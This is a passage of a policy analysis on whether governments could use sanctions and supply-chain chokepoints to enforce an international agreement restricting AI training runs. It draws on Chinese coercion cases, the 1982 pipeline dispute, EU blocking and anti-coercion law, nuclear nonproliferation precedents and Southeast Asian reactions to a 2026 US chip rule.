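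CNAS chose these countries partly because they would be hard to persuade, so the findings probably understate how many states would join. The findings also offer little evidence about Japan or the Netherlands, whose machines matter more to AI. *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Japan, Australia and Britain, also concludes that sanctions need allied support to have their full effect, and advises Washington to prepare rewards as well as penalties. Drezner's review of the statistical evidence found no such benefit from cooperation, but few of the targets in those tests could replace a lost supplier as easily as China could replace many American ones.

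### How an AI violation would differ

A secret training run would most resemble the mildest CNAS scenario, because nobody outside China would feel immediate harm, while coalition members would see the cost of their own sanctions at once. CSIS's *Sunk Costs* predicts that in a Taiwan crisis Beijing would tell Europe and its other partners that the sanctions were ruining the world economy. That argument would be more persuasive if China had only trained a model. CSIS also suggests that Vladimir Putin may have expected to win in Ukraine before the West could organize itself. China could likewise finish an AI system before a coalition organized a response.

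The coalition's members might disagree about whether China had cheated. Suppose the United States accused China of an undeclared training run, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each had an 80 percent chance of finding the evidence convincing. If they judged independently, the chance that all four would be convinced is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. In practice they would share their assessments, which makes agreement more likely, but discrediting one source could then cause several of them to doubt the accusation at once.

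Some of the evidence would probably be secret. An informant in a Chinese laboratory might be the only proof of the run, and publishing what he knew could identify him. Governments have acted on secret evidence before. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Britain in 2018, the British government shared intelligence privately, and more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. But expelling diplomats does far less economic damage to a country than giving up sales to China would.

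In other respects, an AI violation would be easier to punish than a move against Taiwan, especially if the violation were hard to dispute, such as a refused inspection. The Atlantic Council warns that G7 members differ on Taiwan's legal status. With the AI agreement, China would have accepted its duties by signing.

### How China has punished single states

In 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defense battery. China complained that the battery's radar could reach into Chinese territory. Without announcing sanctions, it stopped group tours and kept out Korean entertainment. Often citing fire safety, it also closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, which had provided the land for the battery. The number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017, and Lotte later sold the supermarkets. South Korea kept the battery, but in October 2017 its foreign minister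 said the country would not accept any more, join the American missile-defense network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. China thus gained little in the original dispute, but more in limiting the cooperation that a future coalition would need.

Lithuania angered China in 2021 by letting Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. Melanie Hart recalled on the CSIS program State of Play that Lithuania then disappeared from China's customs database, so its exporters could not clear their goods, while Chinese officials denied that anything had happened. China bought only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports, so the direct cost was small. The threat to companies from other countries was more serious. German investors warned that they might have to close Lithuanian factories if they could not trade with China. Lithuania did not rename the office in response.

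China had more success against the Netherlands. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips used in cars, because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70 percent of its chips. Honda cut production in North America, and German carmakers warned of stoppages. China began granting exemptions after the Busan summit, and on November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order, though the company's Chinese chief executive stayed suspended under a separate court ruling. China had used its control over a cheap part to get a government to back down in about seven weeks, but it did not get the Netherlands to lift its controls on lithography machines, which matter much more for AI.

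Japan has held out longer. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and justify using its armed forces. China responded by severely limiting rare earth exports, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized by Minval Politika in 2026. Japan refused to withdraw the statement, even as the limits remained and its reserves of critical minerals shrank. Its efforts to find other suppliers since the 2010 dispute presumably helped. Washington, which did not want to upset its own relations with China, offered only symbolic support.

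Europe met the same reluctance a few months later, when it was considering new tariffs on Chinese goods and China threatened to retaliate. In June, President Emmanuel Macron of France asked Trump to join forces, but the United States stayed out and the Europeans chose to negotiate with Beijing. These cases suggest that a government will often defend its original decision under pressure but cannot expect its partners to share the cost. They are weaker evidence about a coalition that had agreed on its response beforehand, because none of these states had such an agreement.

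### Pressure from companies at home

China can put pressure on a government through that country's own companies. German carmakers, which sell roughly three in ten of their cars to Chinese buyers, opposed the European Union's tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024. China meanwhile opened investigations into European brandy, pork and dairy products, and Spain, a large pork exporter, called for the EU to reconsider the tariffs. In the October vote, ten member states supported the tariffs, five opposed them, including Germany, and twelve abstained.

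The tariffs took effect anyway, because under EU trade rules only a large majority could have stopped them. Foreign policy sanctions need unanimity, so any one of those five governments could have blocked a similar penalty for an AI violation. The voting rule may matter as much as the lobbying. If a coalition's penalties began automatically and could be stopped only by a majority vote, the coalition could survive the defection of one or two members.

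Companies that make the scarce inputs have the most to lose. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Dutch government would be asking the country's most valuable company to bear much of the cost of enforcement. China can also penalize individual firms. It put five Western companies on its unreliable entities list in 2023 and 2024 combined, and 76 in 2025, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article. Listing can bring bans on trade and investment. Mondaq's *China Tightens Sanctions And Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* describes a second list, used mostly against arms makers that sell nothing in China, as largely symbolic. Even so, China suspended measures against five parties on that list after the Busan summit, and it could offer similar exemptions to divide a coalition.

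CNAS thinks many foreign companies would obey American sanctions even if their own governments imposed none, because they need access to the dollar. This would help only if Washington enforced the sanctions aggressively, and the companies' governments could still tell Beijing that they had not taken part.

### What would show that a coalition can hold

Shared stockpiles would be good evidence that a coalition would hold together, because governments have to pay for them before a crisis. European countries refused to share their oil with the Dutch in 1973. The treaty that created the International Energy Agency a year later provided for sharing when a member lost at least 7 percent of its supply. Rare earths are much easier to store than oil, so stockpiling magnets under a similar rule would be cheap. The United States leads a supply chain group called Pax Silica, which includes Japan and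 South Korea and which HIIA's *Pax Silica* describes as a defense against Chinese pressure over rare earths. If the other members don't help Japan now, while its reserves run down, China has little reason to expect them to do so in an AI dispute.

A compensation fund would address the problem in the ten-state example. Taiwan offered Lithuania similar support in 2022, announcing a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit program. But Taiwan had an obvious interest in the dispute, while members of an AI coalition would have to support a state in a dispute where their own interest was less clear. The *Foreign Affairs* article proposes a mutual defense pact for trade, in which members would respond jointly to economic pressure on any one of them. It adds that Washington would first have to remove Trump's tariffs on its allies, since a government is unlikely to rely on a protector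 that taxes its exports.

Some countries seem interested in working together. In October 2026, 14 economies signed an American-led statement on excess industrial capacity, according to Okun in *Trump needs partners when it comes to China’s overcapacity*. Five of them signed even though Washington was investigating them for the same problem. The signatories agreed to examine five industries, including basic chips, and to discuss coordinated measures. But the statement is not binding and does not name China, so they gave up almost nothing by signing it.

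For an AI agreement, members would also need a way to settle the facts before they argued about penalties. They could appoint a technical panel in advance, give it access to secret evidence from several governments, and set a deadline for its findings. A promise to act on a majority finding would be more useful than a general statement of concern. If the panel had to be unanimous, China could block a finding by persuading one panelist that the evidence was too thin.

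## Whether allies can resist American sanctions or penalize the United States

Washington would lead any coalition against China and could penalize members that dropped out. If an American laboratory broke the agreement with its government's approval, the same allies would have to organize themselves, probably under American threats. They have resisted American sanctions several times since the 1980s, and those disputes are the best evidence of how much American pressure they can withstand. But ignoring another country's sanctions is easier than imposing sanctions, so this record may overstate what allies would do to penalize the United States.

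### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s, West European companies were selling the Soviet Union equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Much of it, especially the turbines and compressors, relied on American technology. When Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European governments reportedly got five hours' warning. Nephew (2019) writes in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* that these governments saw no proof that the Soviets had ordered the crackdown, and suspected it was an excuse because some American officials had wanted to stop the pipeline well before then.

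On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms working under American licenses. European companies began to comply, but their governments stopped them. On July 22 France ordered a French company to supply the technology, according to Past Daily's *France defiant over proposed pipeline*. France later threatened to take over the factory of Dresser-France, an American company's subsidiary, and fill the order itself. Britain, West Germany and Italy also defied the ban. Even Margaret Thatcher, who was close to Reagan, told the House of Commons that it was wrong for one very powerful nation to stop companies from fulfilling existing contracts. Nephew thinks that each government's defiance encouraged the others and made it harder for any of them to back down.

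Washington penalized the companies that delivered. Nephew describes a ban on all their commerce with the United States, although a September press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past predicted only limited sanctions on the Scottish turbine maker John Brown. The penalties also hurt American firms that did business with these companies, and Congress began to oppose the sanctions. *Soviet Pipeline Vote*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, covered a House attempt to overturn the policy.

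On November 13 Reagan lifted both the June extension and the original ban on pipeline equipment. He said the allies had reached an understanding on trade with the Soviet bloc, but the British and French foreign ministers insisted he had acted unilaterally. Over the next six months, European firms signed Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion.

The American position had two weaknesses that could recur in an AI dispute. Reagan refused to bring back the grain embargo, so he was asking European manufacturers to give up Soviet sales while American farmers kept theirs. The ban was also unlikely to stop the pipeline. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported in October that the Soviets had announced production of their own large gas turbine.

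The dispute does not fit well with Drezner's prediction that allies concede more than rivals, at least for governments. The companies did start to give way, however, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Japan appeared willing to comply even though the ban affected its supply of oil equipment for a project near Sakhalin.

### The European blocking statute and its first success

In 1996 the United States passed two laws aimed partly at foreign companies. The Helms-Burton Act let Americans sue companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them, and the D'Amato Act penalized large investments in the oil and gas industries of Iran and Libya. The European Union responded that November with a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists. European courts may not enforce American judgments based on those laws, and companies can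 sue to recover their losses. A company can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company.

The EU also opened a case at the World Trade Organization. President Clinton suspended the right to sue for six months at a time, and his successors did the same until 2019. In 1998 the Clinton administration also waived penalties on the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners for a $2 billion investment in an Iranian gas field. The EU let its WTO case lapse.

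European governments got most of what they wanted, but the statute was rarely tested. Washington kept issuing waivers, so companies seldom had to choose between European and American law. The waivers are better evidence that a united EU could influence an American president who wanted to avoid a trade dispute than that the statute was effective.

### Why the statute failed after 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring American sanctions. The EU, which still supported the agreement, added those sanctions to its blocking statute in August. European companies left Iran anyway. Total had spent less than €40 million on its latest Iranian gas project, while American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing.

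The statute had so little effect because the penalties for violating it were small compared with the American business a company risked by defying Washington. Suppose a company has a contract in Iran worth 5 and American business worth 100. If keeping the contract carries a one-in-five chance of losing the American business, the expected loss is 20, and the company is 15 worse off for keeping it. A European penalty for leaving Iran would have to exceed 15 to make staying worthwhile. Germany's maximum fine was €500,000, and a company could avoid even that by claiming it had left for commercial reasons.

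The statute also gives companies with more to lose in the United States a better defense for obeying American law. In 2018 a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom canceled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The group earned about half of its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute could void such a cancellation, but that German judges had to consider whether keeping the contract would harm the company disproportionately.

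France, Germany and Britain tried to avoid the American financial system. In January 2019 they created INSTEX, a clearinghouse for trade with Iran. A European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European exporter of medicine, and a sister organization would arrange the matching payment in Iran, so no money had to cross the border. But Iran's main export was oil, which INSTEX did not handle, so there were few Iranian exports to match with European ones. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

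The main difference from 1982 was that companies had more to lose. A turbine maker then risked losing American parts and some sales, but a company that kept trading with Iran in 2018 risked losing access to dollars. Drezner explains in *Lose-Lose* that major banks have spent heavily on sanctions compliance over the past quarter-century, so American financial penalties take effect almost at once. Trade embargoes depend much more on other producers' cooperation.

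European governments opposed Washington in both disputes, but they were more united in practice in 1982. They gave particular companies direct orders, and they wanted the pipeline's gas and manufacturing jobs. In 2018 no European government took over a company or promised to cover its losses in the United States, and trade with Iran was too small to justify much sacrifice. The Reagan administration was also divided over the pipeline, so European officials could lobby sympathetic people in Washington.

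A Dutch order to ASML could resemble the French orders of 1982, because it would give one company a specific duty and leave it little choice. But ASML would still need American parts, whereas the manufacturers in 1982 could at least finish the equipment they had in hand.

### What other states could withhold from American AI

Suppose an American laboratory carries out a forbidden training run, the White House defends it, and the agreement's other members want to respond. Together, these members supply nearly everything that goes into an American data center except the chip designs, but the United States can retaliate against each of them.

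| Holder | What it could withhold | Effect on American AI | Likely American reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines, spare parts and servicing | Slows chip factories in the United States, with little effect on existing data centers | Stop supplying light sources from California |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Severe within months | Tariffs on cars, threats to withdraw troops |
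| Taiwan | Processors and packaging | The most severe | Delay weapons |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography | Slows chip factories once stocks run out | Tariffs, pressure over defense |
| China | Refined metals and magnets | Slows the construction of data centers | Withhold chips, software and access to dollars |
| European Union | Customers for American cloud and AI companies | Lost revenue, but no loss of computing power | Tariffs, limits on cloud services, pressure over defense |

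An allied ban on exports to the United States would often fail to cut off American companies, because much of their AI hardware is assembled in Asia. Korean companies ship most of their high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's processors to Taiwan for packaging. South Korea would have to forbid sales for use in American companies' chips anywhere in the world, and then rely on TSMC to comply. A Japanese ban on photoresist exports would face the same problem, since most of the factories that make advanced processors are in Taiwan. The United States has spent years developing rules that apply to its technology in other countries' factories, and its allies have much less experience with such rules.

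Among allies other than Taiwan, South Korea could probably do serious damage fastest, by cutting off its memory chips. According to the price formula used earlier, losing South Korea's 79 percent of the supply would multiply the price by about 23 in the first few months, and the price would still be nearly triple its original level after a year. Micron, the American producer, could not fill that gap quickly. But SK Hynix would lose its best customer, and the South Korean government would be confronting the country that stations about 28,500 troops there to deter North Korea.

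Japan has already used chip materials against a friendly country. In July 2019 it tightened licensing for exports to South Korea of photoresist and two other materials, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan denied that it was retaliating. The major South Korean chip factories kept running because Japan continued to approve shipments and their owners found other sources. Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023. Allies can therefore restrict exports to one another, but the restrictions may be mild.

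The Netherlands and the United States could each stop ASML's production of extreme ultraviolet machines. If the Dutch withheld machines from Intel and the Americans withheld light sources from ASML, ASML could not complete machines for Taiwan or South Korea either. Both governments would want to avoid that outcome, but the Dutch have more to lose because ASML is their most valuable company. Refusing to service machines already in American factories would take effect sooner than banning new ones, but it would also give every chipmaker a reason to doubt ASML's promises.

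European governments would also have to consider their dependence on American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of Europe's cloud computing, including some government systems. After Washington sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A general cut-off would do Europe far more damage, but it would also persuade customers everywhere to leave American providers, so Washington would be more likely to threaten one than to impose it.

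Military dependence on the United States restrains most of these states more than dependence on any single product does. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on American forces or weapons, and none could replace them within a few years. China has no such dependence, and its restrictions on mineral exports in 2025 are the clearest recent case of a state making Washington reverse economic measures.

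### How the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The EU can retaliate against economic pressure under a law called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Commission proposed it in 2021, when China was punishing Lithuania, and it took effect at the end of 2023. Journalists often call it a "trade bazooka" because it allows such a wide range of penalties. The EU could limit imports and exports, restrict American investment, withhold protection for intellectual property, or act against digital services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. The Independent's *What are EU anti-coercion instruments?* explains that the EU could also exclude bids for public contracts if American goods or services made up more than half of their value. Public contracts in the EU are worth about €2 trillion a year.

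| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the suspected coercion | European Commission | Up to four months |
| Confirm that it is coercion | Member governments, by qualified majority | Eight to ten weeks |
| Negotiate with the other country | European Commission | Varies |
| Adopt penalties | European Commission, subject to another vote by the members | In force within three months |

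If each step took the longest time allowed, the process would last about nine months, not counting the negotiations. Associated Press' *What the EU’s ‘trade bazooka’ is and how it works* (2026) puts the minimum at six months. Even six months is twice as long as the training run considered earlier.

A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four states can block a decision if they have more than 35 percent of the population between them. Germany, Italy, Poland and any fourth state would be enough, so Washington would need to win over only a few governments.

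Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper, tests the voting rule against 27 publicly documented cases since 2016 in which a foreign country put economic pressure on EU members. The broadest case involved seven members, and twelve members appear in none of the cases. The victims would therefore always have needed many votes from governments that had suffered no harm. The paper proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that governments vote only on the penalties. This would remove one obstacle, but the same governments could still reject the penalties.

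A more basic problem with using the instrument to enforce an AI agreement is that it applies only to coercion. Antena 3's *Macron vrea “activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție” al UE împotriva SUA* explains that the law defines coercion as economic pressure meant to force a political or economic choice on the EU or one of its members. A secret training run in Texas does not meet that definition. The EU could use the instrument only later, for example if Washington threatened tariffs to stop the Dutch government from restricting ASML's exports. The instrument is therefore better suited to protecting a government that enforces the agreement than to punishing the original violation.

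### The Greenland dispute of January 2026

In January 2026 Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on eight European countries unless the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. This was an unusually clear case of coercion, and President Macron of France wanted the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Associated Press reported that most of the EU's 27 members were skeptical.

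EU governments were more willing to use ordinary tariffs, and they prepared possible duties on €93 billion of American goods. The European Parliament considered blocking a trade agreement with the United States. Trump withdrew the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general, so the EU did not have to choose a response.

American share prices had also fallen sharply that week, and nobody can separate the effect of Europe's preparations from Trump's other reasons for retreating. Supporters of the instrument could still call the retreat a success, since the Commission says the instrument's main purpose is deterrence. Most EU governments hesitated even though six of the eight threatened countries were members and the demand concerned a member's own territory. They would presumably hesitate more over a training run whose danger their own experts disputed.

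In October 2026 France and Germany called for a rapid-response measure against countries that use trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026), however, argues that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the real constraint is political. The Greenland dispute supports this view. The Commission is also preparing a fund or similar "solidarity mechanism" for members that suffer retaliation. This might matter more than another list of penalties, because it would give an exposed government such as the Dutch a reason to risk retaliation.

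A new American law could soon cause another dispute. The law, signed on September 18, 2026, authorizes tariffs of up to 100 percent on certain countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to Xinhua's *China opposes "secondary sanctions," urges U.S. to maintain stable trade ties* (2026). While the bill was before Congress, Hlaváček (2026) warned in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire* that it was heading for a conflict with the EU's anti-coercion rules.

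### China's blocking rules

China has built similar laws since 2020 and has started to use them much more readily. Its blocking rules of January 2021 let the Commerce Ministry forbid anyone in China to obey a foreign sanction that it considers an improper use of extraterritorial authority. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, lets the government retaliate and lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by implementing foreign sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two more regulations from April 2026, one against foreign extraterritorial measures in general and one on supply chain security.

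China's Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order on May 2, 2026. The ministry told everyone in China, including subsidiaries of foreign companies, to disregard US sanctions imposed on five Chinese refineries for allegedly buying Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that violators risk fines and lawsuits but can apply for exemptions.

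Just before the order, however, the Chinese financial regulator had told the largest lenders to pause new loans to the same refineries, according to Bloomberg sources in The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. Washington had warned two Chinese banks that they could face sanctions themselves. The Chinese government can direct its banks far more easily than European governments can direct theirs, yet it apparently did not want them to risk their access to dollars. This is strong evidence that American financial power, more than weak European resolve, explains what happened after 2018. The order may still have had some diplomatic value, since Trump said after his visit to Beijing that month that he was considering lifting the sanctions.

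Chinese courts could make it more expensive for companies to comply with American sanctions. In early 2026 a state-controlled energy company, Haiyue, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that the banks had withheld under American sanctions. The cases are pending. If Haiyue wins, a Chinese court could take from a bank's Chinese business roughly what its American parent had frozen, although that is a small sum for a large bank.

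These laws would do little against a chip embargo, because forbidding local companies to join one would not supply China with Nvidia processors. To penalize the United States, China has to retaliate, and it has done so against selected American companies. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten of them, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Tao and Qi (2026), in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, report that the ban also forbids people in other countries to pass on such goods of Chinese origin. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, quoted by Baptista (2026), in *China hits back at US with sanctions and tighter export controls*, sees both governments choosing "calibrated, targeted measures rather than sweeping ones".

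The regulation on extraterritorial measures could also interfere with inspections. China first used it on May 15, 2026, to forbid cooperation with an EU investigation of subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The EU had reportedly demanded records from Chinese banks. Inspectors looking for a secret training run would want similar records, such as electricity bills and chip purchases. An AI agreement would need to exempt inspectors explicitly, or a Chinese data center operator might break the law by answering their questions.

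### Penalties that are lawful, affordable and likely

A penalty would have the firmest legal basis if the AI agreement listed it, because the United States would have accepted it by signing. Otherwise, international law generally lets an injured state suspend some of its own duties toward the violator, as long as the response is proportionate and reversible. Trade restrictions might still violate WTO rules unless a government could invoke the security exception.

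EU foreign policy sanctions would need unanimity, but European regulators could act against an AI company without it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for violations, and can restrict the model's sale in Europe. A forbidden training run would not automatically violate the Act, but a laboratory that hid one might also have withheld safety information that the Act requires. The company could challenge the decision in court, which would delay the penalty. The penalty would do European customers little harm if rival models were available.

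Governments could also stop buying from the laboratory, as China and the United States have done with some of each other's companies. China barred 46 American companies from its government procurement in June 2026, and in October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry protested that order. If European agencies, Japan and South Korea all dropped one American company's models for a year, the company would lose some revenue and its competitors would gain. This is one of the few joint penalties that allies could bear, because no chip factory would close.

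Withholding memory or processors would do much more damage, but it is the least likely response, because neither South Korea nor Taiwan could count on compensation from the EU or Japan. A Dutch delay in servicing machines is slightly more plausible, especially if the Dutch government could describe it as a licensing problem, as China did with its own exports. But if the Dutch denied that the delay was a penalty, it would be as hard to use for enforcement as China's unofficial penalties.

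China is much more likely to impose a serious material penalty. It could delay magnet shipments to American data center suppliers within weeks, without a vote. But European governments might not want to join in, since Chinese mineral restrictions have hurt many of them too. A joint response would therefore probably combine Chinese export delays with separate European action against the laboratory, and each government would make its own demand.

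The penalties allies could afford to impose would fall mainly on the laboratory, so they would work best if it had acted without White House support. If the American government wanted the training run, it could cover the laboratory's lost sales with a defense contract.

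## Whether sanctions work only against states outside the center

Many people who doubt that sanctions could restrain the United States or China think they would work against a peripheral state like Malaysia. Malaysia could not rescue a laboratory with a defense contract, because money would not replace the American chips the laboratory needed. Disputes over nuclear weapons and missiles offer a test of whether sanctions work only against weaker states, because Washington pressed both weak and strong states to give up similar programs.

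### Nuclear and missile programs

South Korea began working toward a nuclear weapon in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American soldiers from the country. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials told Seoul to cancel the purchase. They threatened to block loans for a power reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea canceled the purchase in early 1976.

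Taiwan started its own nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It relied on the United States for weapons and for the enriched uranium that fueled its power plants. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, but it later resumed the work in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute, informed the CIA about the work and fled to the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor permanently.

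India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A 1994 American law already required sanctions for such tests, so both governments knew roughly what to expect. The United States ended military sales and most aid, and opposed World Bank loans to either country. Washington wanted both countries to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop making material for bombs. But the law also cut off credit for buying American crops, and Pakistan was a large customer for wheat from the Pacific Northwest. Congress exempted farm exports in July and let the president waive most of the other sanctions that autumn. President Bush removed the rest in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

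In 1991 the United States restricted technology sales to two Chinese companies over missile transfers to Pakistan. It lifted the restrictions in 1992, after China promised to follow international limits on missile exports. In 1993 it imposed new sanctions over further transfers. These blocked sales of American satellites, whose makers wanted to launch them on Chinese rockets and lobbied against the ban. The United States lifted the ban in 1994 in return for a more specific promise. American intelligence agencies later concluded that China had supplied Pakistan with complete missiles, apparently after the first promise.

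| Target | American demand | What the target depended on | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Cancel the reprocessing plant | American troops and reactor loans | Threats only | Canceled it |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Give up reprocessing, later close the reactor | American weapons and reactor fuel | Private threats | Promised, cheated, then closed it |
| India, 1998 | Sign the test ban, stop making bomb material | Some foreign lending | Loss of aid, loans and military sales | Stopped testing, kept its weapons |
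| Pakistan, 1998 | The same | Foreign loans, needed urgently | The same | The same |
| China, 1991–94 | Stop missile exports to Pakistan | American satellites and computers | Limits on technology sales | Made promises and apparently broke the first |

### Size or alliance

South Korea and Taiwan were both small and both under American protection, so their cases alone cannot show which mattered more. The cases of Pakistan and North Korea indicate that economic weakness alone does not make a state give in. Pakistan was far weaker than India and came close to defaulting on its foreign debt in 1998, but it conceded no more than India did. North Korea, which Drezner pairs with South Korea in a chapter of *The Sanctions Paradox*, was poorer still, yet it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 despite decades of American sanctions.

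Alliances explain more of the pattern, as Drezner's theory predicts. South Korea wanted a bomb because it doubted that the United States would go on defending it, and American officials could threaten to withdraw that protection. The United States had no comparable leverage over Pakistan, whose main enemy, India, had just tested nuclear weapons. Friendly relations were also not enough when a state didn't depend on American support. In 1963 President Kennedy warned Israel that its nuclear work could jeopardize that support, but Israel, which bought most of its major weapons from France at the time, continued the work.

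Timing may also explain the different outcomes. South Korea and Taiwan had not yet built a nuclear weapon when they yielded, while India and Pakistan had already tested theirs. A state still waiting for AI chips is closer to South Korea's position, while one that has finished a forbidden training run is closer to Pakistan's because it already has most of what it wanted.

### How five countries responded to the American chip rule

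Malaysia and Indonesia are not American allies, so their reactions to the November 2026 chip rule help show what dependence can achieve without an alliance. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it helps with enforcement when deciding on licenses for these two countries, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Countries that tolerate evasion could face controls on other kinds of chips and a lower status in the American export control system, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). The five governments can therefore improve their treatment by changing their conduct, which China cannot do under the same rule.

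Investors reacted first. Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to data center construction, each fell nearly 20 percent on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*.

| Country | Investment at stake | Early official response |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud projects approved in January–September 2026 | Promised to comply |
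| Thailand | About $22.6 billion of data center investment by February 2026 | Central bank expected a limited effect |
| Indonesia | $10.7 billion in January–September 2026, in a category that is mostly data centers | Customer checks and talks with Washington |
| Singapore | Its role as a base for companies that buy chips for use elsewhere | Talks on "trusted access" |
| Brazil | No comparable estimate | A task force and a possible challenge |

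The investment totals include many projects that serve no Chinese customers, and the likely damage to a whole economy is much smaller than those totals. The Malaysian bank CIMB considered a worst case in which data centers suffered six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction was late. This would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia's economy had grown by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

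Nobody knows exactly how much of the business is Chinese. Industry sources put it at about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) gives a range of 32 to 63 percent for Southeast Asia. Malaysian law had never required data centers to reveal who used their computers.

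Malaysia changed course quickly after Washington acted against Megaspeed, a suspected chip smuggler. On November 10 the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's local arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because no foreign authority had sent credible evidence or a formal request. Two weeks later Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the trade ministry then had data center operators told not to host or serve those companies. Malaysia is also preparing a law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Inspectors for an AI agreement would need much the same information.

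Indonesia chose a similar course but defended its position more openly. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said in The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) that Indonesia was nonaligned and used its chips in line with international law. Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) describes three steps she announced ten days later. Ministries would agree on a common position, data center operators would check who their customers were and what they were computing, and the government would negotiate with Washington over licenses.

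Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, spoke to the head of BIS the day after the announcement. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.

Of the five governments, only Brazil's was reported to be considering a challenge. But its officials also recognized how much control the United States had over chip supplies and were not very concerned about the rule, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

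In Thailand, the effects soon reached individual projects. UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制 駐泰業者：部分投資案暫停、對前景仍樂觀* quotes a manager at a Chinese contractor who said at a conference that some potential customers had paused their plans. He had also heard that some owners wanted to sell their data centers, but a building without chips might not attract a buyer. A Japanese operator at the conference expected no direct effect.

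These early responses support the claim that pressure works on peripheral states. Malaysia hosts the Lynas rare earth refinery and Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, so both could in principle have threatened to retaliate, but neither did in its first statements. If Malaysia had closed the refinery, it would have lost jobs and investment without getting any chips.

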